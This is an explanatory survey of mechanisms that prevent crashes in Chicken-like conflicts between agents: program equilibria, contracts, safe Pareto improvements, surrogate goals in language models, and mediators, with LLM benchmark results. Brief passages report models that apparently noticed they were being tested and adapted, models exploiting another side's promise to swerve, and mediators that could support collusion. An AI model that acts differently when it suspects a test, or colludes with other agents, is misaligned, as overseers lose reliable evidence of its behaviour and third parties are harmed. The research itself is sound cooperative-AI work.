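If two players both adopt the original rule, each is bound to swerve only if the other is, so the rule doesn't determine whether either is bound. Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this circularity in 2004 by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other program's code before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) explains that, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The equivalent program for Chicken swerves if it meets an exact copy and goes straight otherwise.

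Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria of this kind "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two programs that behave identically but differ by one comma would not recognise each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both would then defect, as they would have done anyway, but in Chicken they would crash. If recognition fails in more than 1/9 of games, the players crash more often than in the mixed equilibrium, although their average payoff stays above that equilibrium's 4.67 until recognition fails in 2/9 of games. The milder rule is much safer. If two programs each go straight a seventh of the time when they fail to recognise each other, they crash in only 2% of those failures and average 5.5 across them.

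Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text, so that programs that act the same are treated the same way. For example, a program might simulate what its opponent would do against it and then do the same. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, but they will stop if each has a small chance of swerving without running a simulation, much as Hutter's learners sometimes had to act without predicting. The last program in the chain of simulations then swerves and the others copy it, so both programs swerve. Against a program that always goes straight, this kind of program nearly always goes straight too. This comes close to the rule at the start of this section but avoids its circularity.

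### What conditional commitments can support

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides mutual swerving. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that a single, fairly simple system of voluntary conditional commitments has equilibria that produce every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs in a two-player game. A pair is feasible if the players could reach it by some joint plan, including a random one. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself without the other's help.

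In the working example, each player can guarantee itself 2 by swerving. So there are equilibria in which both players always swerve, in which they toss a coin for who yields, and in which one of them always yields. Some equilibria are terrible. Suppose both programs plan to crash in two thirds of games and swerve in the rest, and each goes straight every time if the other departs from the plan. Following the plan is worth 2 on average and departing is worth at most 2, so neither gains by departing.

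Players need to randomise together to reach all of these outcomes. Fortnow (2009) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Tennenholtz's result covers players who randomise separately, while Kalai and colleagues' result covers joint randomisation. Kalai and colleagues use lotteries that the two players control jointly, like the coin toss by message described earlier. In the working example, two players who randomise separately with the same probabilities can average 4.5 each only by crashing in 13% of games. With a joint coin toss, they can reach that average without crashing.

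With so many possible equilibria, the players still have to coordinate on one. If A's program accepts only mutual swerving and B's accepts only A yielding, the programs are incompatible and the players crash. A could instead submit a flexible program, which proposes mutual swerving but yields if B's program accepts nothing else. But if both players choose between a flexible program and an inflexible one that accepts only the other player yielding, they face the same payoffs as in the working example: 6 each if both programs are flexible, 2 for the flexible player and 7 for the inflexible one if they differ, and 0 each if both are inflexible.

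Adding more conditions doesn't remove the difficulty. Each player could promise to drop its demand if it turned out to clash with the other's, but opponents could exploit this promise just as they could exploit an open-minded agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that AIs might therefore stick to unconditional demands.

### Learners that propose and accept deals

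Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, designed a simpler kind of conditional commitment that reinforcement learners can use without seeing each other's code. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and then decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they must all act as proposed; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

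The differentiable commitment learning algorithm trains each agent to make proposals, accept or refuse them, and act when there is no deal. It adjusts an agent's proposals partly according to how they affect other agents' willingness to commit, using those agents' actual or estimated policies. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting independently.

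In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when there was no deal. Independent learners and learners that could offer each other payments both ended up defecting. The new agents also cooperated in a 16-step grid game, and they accepted over 99% of joint proposals in a public goods game with up to ten players.

The most relevant result for Chicken comes from a game in which both agents could gain only by taking turns. An agent that chose one of the two actions gained 2 if the other agent held back, and the agent that held back lost 1. If both chose the same action, neither gained anything, so no deal about a single round could help both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, they learned to alternate, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round.

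None of these games is Chicken, where the procedure's success would probably depend on what happens after a refusal. If both agents expect the mixed equilibrium, which gives each of them 4.67, both should accept a plan in which they both swerve and get 6 each. But ordinary learners in Chicken usually end up with one agent always yielding. The agent that goes straight then gets 7 without a deal and has no reason to accept 6. Commitment would have to become attractive before this pattern set in.

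### Contracts between language-model agents

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 agents a looser commitment device. One agent, chosen at random, could propose a contract under which anyone who acted selfishly would pay the others an amount set by the proposer. Agents could still break the contract, but the game's software then collected the payment.

| Game | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts |
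|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | 60 |
| Public goods | 60 | 84 |
| Harvest (agents share apples that regrow more slowly when overpicked) | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The samples were small, with ten runs of each of the first two games and five of each version of Harvest. In one public goods run, one agent refused the contracts and contributed nothing, and the others followed. When only half of the agents in Harvest could use contracts, they earned more than the others, who responded by picking apples more aggressively. Giving agents more freedom over the contract terms made their results worse, which Yan and colleagues attributed to the limits of the models available at the time.

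None of these three games is Chicken either, but this type of contract would suit it. As with the bonds discussed earlier, a penalty slightly above 1 for going straight would make both players swerve. Neither player wanted to be the only one to post a bond, but a contract that takes effect only when both sign solves that problem.

Outside a simulation, something has to collect the payments. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain where everyone can inspect it, could hold deposits from both players and pay them out by a fixed rule. Decentralised commitment devices use this idea to avoid relying on a single trusted third party. The program still needs accurate information from outside the blockchain about who went straight.

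A player who expects to win without a contract will not sign one. If you think the other player will go straight less than one time in seven, you expect a payoff of more than 6 from going straight. Both players can believe this about each other, refuse to sign, and crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the same point about agreeing to a coin toss in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). They add that a player may claim to expect victory as a bargaining tactic.

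### Keeping the contest but replacing the crash

Players who can't agree on who should yield may still agree to make a clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. A country gets 2 if it sends its army and the other holds back, and 0 in the reverse case. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both send their armies, they go to war and each gets −3. These payoffs make the dispute a game of Chicken.

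Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain well but whose choices it can't predict. The parliaments could tell the commissions to send only a political leader instead of an army, and to score a clash between the two leaders as −3, the same as a war. The commissions then face the same scores as before, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, nobody fights, and each country actually gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so both demand it one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff by 0.25.

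Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves every principal (here, each country) at least as well off as without it, however the delegates would have played. The principals don't have to predict who would have won or agree on what is fair. The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

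In the working example, suppose two delivery companies replace a collision between their robots with a compulsory stop that is worth 1 to each company instead of 0. The robots' software still scores it as 0, so they play as before, each going straight a third of the time. One game in nine ends in a stop instead of a crash, which raises each company's average payoff by 1/9, from 4.67 to 4.78. The gain would be larger if the robots played badly, for example by still going straight a third of the time when a crash is worth −20. The stop would then raise each company's average payoff by 2.33.

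The companies could also leave the robots' demands unchanged and add a clause for when those demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this renegotiation. If each program recognises the clause in the other, the two bargain as they otherwise would, and if they fail, they switch to an outcome that is better for both than conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could simulate a war instead of fighting it, and honour the result. It cites single combat as a historical precedent.

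### If agents know that the crash is cheap

The most serious danger is that agents will take more risks once a clash does less damage, as with the robots' automatic brakes. The next table compares robots that keep playing as if a clash were worth 0 with robots that respond to its actual value by playing the symmetric equilibrium of the changed game.

| Value of a clash to each company | Average payoff if robots play as before | Clashes if robots respond | Average payoff if robots respond |
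|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 11% | 4.67 |
| 1 | 4.78 | 25% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.89 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 100% | 6.00 |

A stop worth 1 helps the companies slightly if the robots ignore it, but hurts them six times as much if the robots adjust to it. The margin for error is small, because each robot went straight 33% of the time before and both companies lose if that rises above about 36%. A stop worth 2 is worse, because yielding is then no better than clashing and the robots go straight every time. The last row is safe because it replaces the clash with mutual swerving, but a company that expected to win 7 would not agree to that unless it trusted the robots to play as before.

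The obvious safeguard is to accept the substitution only if it will not make the other side's agent bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. In the weaker one, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart accepts the substitution. In the stronger one, those demands are also the same ones it would have made had it known from the start that the counterpart would refuse.

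The difference matters for training. Suppose a developer expects everyone to use the compulsory stop and trains a robot that goes straight half the time against anyone. The robot passes the weaker test because it treats all opponents alike. But if two such robots meet without the stop, they crash for real in a quarter of games and average only 3.75. The center says it is an open question which version agents would need to satisfy. It also suggests that the order of decisions may matter, because an agent that already cares about the substitute when it sets its demands has a reason not to inflate them.

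Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to use an outside investor to prevent the crash while still leaving the players with the payoffs of one. In the working example, the players choose "straight" or "swerve" only as labels. Whatever they choose, both then swerve, which gives them 12 in total. They make payments so that each ends up with the payoff its label would have earned in the original game, and the investor gets the rest. If both choose "straight", each player hands over its whole 6. If only one does, it ends up with 7, the other with 2 and the investor with 3.

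Before play, the investor pays for this right. It is worth 2.67 on average in the mixed equilibrium, so if the investor pays full price and the players split the money, each averages 4.67 + 1.33 = 6. Nobody crashes, and neither player has a reason to become tougher, because if both choose "straight" they still lose as much as they would in a crash.

The scheme works only if money can make up for every loss and the players can afford to pay. With a crash payoff of −20, each would owe 26 if both chose "straight". The investor also profits when the players clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume it can't influence them. They suggest hiding the sale price until after play so that it doesn't affect what the players expect of each other.

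### Trust, and which substitute to use

Unlike a crash, a substitute for one works only if both sides respect it. If both robots are supposed to stop, one that drives on anyway gets 7 instead of 1. In the desert dispute, a country that sends its leader while the other sends its army gets −5, which is worse than war. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each instruction conditional on the other side giving the same one, and show that safe Pareto improvements can be program equilibria. This again requires verifying what a machine will do. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, agents must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which is harder than checking what it does.

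The players may also disagree about which substitute to use. In the working example, they could replace the crash with both swerving, A going first, or B going first. All three are better for both players than a crash. But if each insists on going first, the choice of substitute becomes another game of Chicken.

The stakes are lower this time, because the substitute applies only in the 1/9 of games that would have ended in a crash. Getting 7 instead of 2 in those games raises a player's average payoff by 5/9. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can avoid the dispute, and often still gain, by accepting whichever improvement the other side wants. A player who always accepted the worse version would gain 2/9 on average, as long as the robots kept playing as before.

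DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each prefers to use renegotiation, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the working example, each player would get at least 2. But the table above shows that a guarantee of 2 is dangerous if it makes agents tougher. The Center on Long-Term Risk has concluded that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking for a similar reason. The algorithm offers a fallback unconditionally, so other agents can exploit it.

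### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent leaves a market. Bob could have made his agent as averse to Alice burning $100 of her own money as it is to the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would not be harmed.

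Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far less capable than those of late 2026.

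Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on suitable examples worked best, and a three-step method came close, in which the model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then answers the rewritten message in a fresh conversation. That conversation contains no sign that the original threat was harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues had worried that a model told the threat was harmless would be less likely to give in, which is the same danger as robots becoming tougher when a clash does little damage.

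The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. With GPT-3.5, however, the method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threats.

These results show that developers can control how a model responds to such threats, but they provide little evidence about how models respond by default. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones as often as to real ones, so the researchers wrote prompts to prevent both. The experiments did not include Chicken, and they covered only the target's side of a threat, not whether a threatening agent would trust the surrogate goal and switch to burning money.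 If the target treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but that would also change how it treats opponents who know nothing about the surrogate goal.

Models may not come up with such arrangements themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, in its experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. It plans to test how often they recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements. Developers could also rule these improvements out by accident. For example, a strict ban on an AI system changing its own values without human approval is a sensible precaution, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it could not reach anyone for approval.

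## Mediators, and the mechanisms compared on the same games

Conditional commitments need enforced contracts or programs that can read each other. A mediator can prevent crashes in Chicken without either, by giving each player private advice they are free to ignore. Aumann described such schemes in 1974.

### How private advice prevents crashes

In the working example, suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3: both players swerve, only A swerves, or only B swerves. The mediator then tells each player only whether to swerve or go straight. Both players know how the mediator chooses.

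A player who hears "straight" knows that the other has heard "swerve", because the mediator never sends both straight. Going straight is worth 7 and swerving 6, so the player obeys. A player who hears "swerve" can't tell what the other has heard, since "swerve" and "straight" are equally likely. Swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so this player obeys too. Neither player gains by disobeying if the other obeys, which makes the scheme a correlated equilibrium. Nobody crashes, and each player expects a payoff of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, compared with 4.67 for silent play and 4.5 for a public coin toss.

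The improvement over the coin comes from the games in which both players swerve, and those depend on secrecy. If the mediator announced both parts, a player who knew the other would swerve would go straight. If only A secretly learns both parts, A goes straight whenever B hears "swerve", which raises A's average to 5.33 and lowers B's to 3.67, still without crashes. If both players learn both parts, they have no guidance in the third of games where both hear "swerve". If they play the mixed equilibrium in those games, they crash in 1/27 of all games and average 4.56 overall.

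The mediator can raise the average to 5.25 by telling both players to swerve in half of all games. A player told to swerve then expects the other to go straight with probability 1/3, which makes swerving and going straight equally good. If the mediator told both to swerve more often, a player told to swerve would do better by going straight. When crashes are worse, the mediator can have both players swerve more often. At a crash payoff of −20, both can swerve in 11/12 of games, and each averages 5.875. This is slightly more than they get from silent play, so they can avoid crashes without giving up any of their average payoff, which they could not do with the coin toss.

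A correlated equilibrium can also make the game more dangerous. Suppose the mediator tells both players to go straight in a fifth of games, and tells only one, chosen at random, to do so in the rest. A player told to go straight thinks the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so they gain nothing by disobeying. The players crash in 20% of games, nearly twice the rate without communication, and their average payoff is only 3.6.

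### Whether people take the advice

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, gave both kinds of advice to 192 people, mostly students. A player earned 9 for going straight against a swerver, 7 when both swerved, 3 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, players crash 16% of the time. Everyone played 20 rounds with advice and 20 without, against changing opponents, and knew the probabilities used to generate the advice.

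| Advice | Crashes if all obey | Advice followed | Actual crashes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| Good: the three outcomes without a crash, equally often | 0% | 73% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss: one hears "straight", the other "swerve" | 0% | 67% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| Bad: both hear "straight" in a fifth of games, otherwise as for the coin | 20% | 54% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
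| Too good: both hear "swerve" in four fifths of games | 0% | 60% | 16.9% | 5.35 |

Players who ignored the advice and kept to the mixed equilibrium would have matched it 48% to 58% of the time by chance. People followed the advice clearly more often than that only with the good advice and the coin toss. The too-good advice isn't an equilibrium, because a player told to swerve does better by going straight. With either the bad or the too-good advice, the share of people who obeyed "swerve" fell from about three quarters to just over half during the 20 rounds.

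Even good advice prevented few crashes, and the differences in average payoff were not statistically significant. If each player disobeys with probability e, whatever the advice, they crash with probability (2e − e²)/3 under the good scheme. In the working example, this exceeds the crash rate without communication when e is above about 18%. In Duffy and Feltovich's game the threshold is about 28%, and their players disobeyed 27% of the time.

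The coin toss prevented more crashes even though people obeyed it less often. People told to swerve obeyed 78% of the time, while those told to go straight obeyed only 57% of the time, and swerving when told to go straight can't cause a crash.

An earlier experiment suggests why people disobey. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) gave subjects private advice meant to bring about a correlated equilibrium in a similar game. Duffy and Feltovich report that subjects followed about 80% of the advice. Subjects followed it more often when they played against robots that always obeyed, even if another person collected the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma therefore attribute the disobedience to doubt about what the other player will do, not to concern about the other's payoff.

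Such doubt matters most to a player who is told "straight". In the working example, obeying is best only if the other player is at least two thirds likely to swerve. With a crash payoff of −20, that threshold rises to 96%. Players with slight doubts will then swerve, which is safe but forfeits some of the benefit. AI agents could remove the doubt if each could check that the other's software always follows the advice, but they would again face the difficulty of verifying a machine.

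### Fifteen language models in 379 games of Chicken

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, compared several mechanisms on language models, using scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. GPT-5.1 matched the risks to six simple games, wrote a story for each side with payoffs attached, and filtered out stories that were unrealistic or didn't fit the game. This left 1,535 scenarios, such as arms races and data breaches, of which 379 are games of Chicken.

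In the standard test, a model reads one side's story, without the numerical payoffs, and chooses an action. It then does the same for the other side in a separate query, so in effect it plays against itself without communicating. In 0.34% of the sampled reasoning records, the models showed signs of suspecting a test and adapting to it.

The main score is the share of scenarios in which the two players' choices give the highest total payoff. The 15 models averaged 0.61 across all games, 0.77 in Chicken, and 0.47 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Individual models' scores in Chicken ranged from 0.36 to 0.92.

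The score is least clear-cut in Chicken. Mutual swerving gives the highest total in the working example, 12 against 9 when one player yields, but the definition of Chicken doesn't guarantee this. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, mutual swerving is the only best outcome in 61% of cases, ties with one side yielding in 33%, and is worse in 6%. GPT-5.1 made up the payoffs behind these totals. When the researchers redrew the payoffs at random without changing how each side ranked the outcomes, the best outcome in Chicken changed in 67% of draws, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

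The score also doesn't measure crashes, because it often counts one side yielding as a failure. Two of the benchmark's other measures help here. One shows how often a model reached the outcome that is best for the worse-off side, which in Chicken is mutual swerving. The other shows how often exactly one side yielded. The remainder consists of crashes and unusable answers, so it is an upper limit on the crash rate:

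| Model | Score in Chicken | Both swerved | One yielded | Crash or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.92 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.36 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of all 15 | 0.77 | 77% | 13% | 10% |

Most of the models were cautious, as in the cross-provider study of silent play. Their caution doesn't seem to depend on the stories, since showing them only a payoff table raised the average score in Chicken by 2 points. The same change lowered the average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 47 points. But adding payoffs to the stories lowered the combined score for the two games by 10.6 points.

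### Five interventions, two of which backfired

Cobben and colleagues then added a few sentences to each story to represent a mechanism, and tested six of the models. They wrote four versions of each addition. In Chicken, the additions normally pointed towards swerving:

| Intervention | What each side reads | Best reply in the working example, if it believes this |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will swerve | Go straight |
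| Contract | The other side has bound itself to swerve | Go straight |
| Mediator | An independent mediator privately recommends that you swerve | Depends on what the other side heard |
| Penalties | Both sides have signed a contract, and you will pay heavily if you don't swerve | Swerve |
| Payment | The other side will pay you well to swerve | Swerve |

Across all six games, the average score without intervention was 0.62. The mediator raised it most, by 0.31, and the contract least, by 0.03. In Chicken, however, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with the message and to 38% with the contract, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight.

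This is the clearest evidence so far that reassurance can be dangerous between language models in Chicken. Messages reduced crashes in the Snowdrift experiments, but those agents played ten rounds and were told not to reveal their intentions. Here, each agent read an explicit promise to swerve, and many took advantage of it.

The contract result is weak evidence about real contracts. Each model read that the other side was bound to swerve, but both remained free to go straight. If the contracts had been genuine, both sides would have swerved. The experiment shows what happens when agents believe false assurances about each other, which could also happen if someone forged or misreported a commitment.

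The mediator's success also needs qualifying. In Chicken it always recommended the same action to both sides, with no random draw, so it was closer to Duffy and Feltovich's too-good advice than to Aumann's scheme. People learned to ignore such advice over 20 rounds, but the models chose only once and had no chance to learn. The prompt additions also described the mediator as respected or impartial and praised its recommendation, and models may simply follow advice that a prompt presents as wise. Having the same mediator recommend something harmful would be one way to test this.

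The large overall gain also needn't mean a large gain in Chicken, where most models already swerved. With the mediator, the average score across all scenarios reached 0.93. If every scenario counts equally, the score in Chicken was at least 0.72 even if all the remaining failures happened there, so it did not collapse, but it may have improved little or not at all.

### Mediators that act for the agents

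*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more powerful mediator, which chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it. It publishes its plan in advance, and the plan can depend on which agents delegate. A navigation system that coordinates the routes of all its users works similarly.

In the working example, such a mediator could swerve for both players if both delegate, and go straight a third of the time for a player who delegates alone. A player who expects the other to delegate then gets 6 by delegating too, and 4.67 by staying out, whichever action it chooses. Delegating is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives each player more than the 5.25 that a mediator can achieve with advice alone. The payoff is higher because a player who has delegated can't go straight on learning that the other will swerve.

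Tewolde and colleagues compared this kind of mediation with three other mechanisms: repeated play, reputation and contracts. A contract set automatic payments between players based on their actions, and took effect only if every player accepted it. For both mediation and contracts, each agent wrote a proposal, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The players were six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, instructed to maximise their own points.

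The four main games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price. None of them was Chicken. The next table scales payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after models that earned more had gradually taken a larger share of the population.

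| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with opponents' histories and those of their past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with opponents' histories only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

At first, contracts did better than mediation, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked its action at random so that it would be unpredictable. Weak mediator proposals were less of a problem, because one good proposal was often enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegation an equilibrium.

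Contracts ranked first here and last in Cobben and colleagues' comparison because the two experiments used different kinds of contract. In one, the contract changed an agent's payoff from its own action, which in Chicken can make swerving the best choice. In the other, the agent only learned what its opponent would do, which makes going straight more tempting.

In theory, the results could carry over to Chicken. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms except the simpler version of reputation can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. For mechanisms that depend on continued play, this holds only if play is likely enough to continue. Mutual swerving in the working example qualifies, because it gives each player 6, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium. However, the proof doesn't show that agents will choose this outcome. An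 agent that expects to win outright may vote against a mediator that supports mutual swerving, just as it would refuse a contract.

### Whether the gains survive pressure to win

Selection made the mechanisms in Tewolde and colleagues' study more effective, which is encouraging because competition often has the opposite effect. But selection only changed how common each of the six models was. No model learned a new strategy, and nobody trained an agent to exploit a mediator. The reinforcement learners that crashed in most of their rounds against each other are a reason to be cautious.

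For Chicken, the effect of such pressure should depend on how the mediator treats an agent that delegates alone. Suppose some agents always delegate and others never do and always go straight. If the mediator goes straight a third of the time for a lone delegator, the payoffs to the agent in each row are:

| | Against a delegator | Against an agent that always goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 6 | 1.33 |
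| Always goes straight | 4.67 | 0 |

Delegating earns a higher payoff against both kinds of opponent, so selection would gradually eliminate the agents that always go straight. If the mediator always swerved for a lone delegator, those agents would get 7 against delegators. Selection would then leave a third of the population always going straight, and one encounter in nine would end in a crash, as in the mixed equilibrium. A mediator that doesn't always swerve prevents this, but it has to risk some crashes while those agents are being eliminated.

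Advice is more fragile, because an agent trained to win against opponents that are always told to swerve and always obey would learn to go straight and collect 7. Aumann's scheme is more robust, because an agent gains nothing on average by disobeying when its opponent obeys. None of these studies trained language models under either scheme.

### Who would run the mediator

The mediator could be a road authority for cars, a marketplace for trading agents, or a developer whose agents deal with a rival's. Any of these may favour one side. In the working example, a corrupt adviser could tell A to go straight and B to swerve every time. B would still do best to obey, since it gets 2 by swerving and 0 by crashing. The adviser would prevent crashes as promised, but A would always get 7 and B only 2.

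B could detect this over repeated games by counting how often it is told to swerve. Under the original scheme, that should happen in two thirds of games, and the chance of it happening 20 times in a row is about 0.03%. An agent in a single encounter can't do this, so it would have to rely on an audit of the mediator's software, which would also have to establish that the mediator keeps its advice private. A mediator that acts for the agents is easier to check if its plan is published, but agents must still trust it to follow the plan and to correctly identify which agents have delegated to it.

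A mediator that both players trust may still harm other people. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Rival sellers, for example, could avoid a price war by letting the same pricing service act for them.
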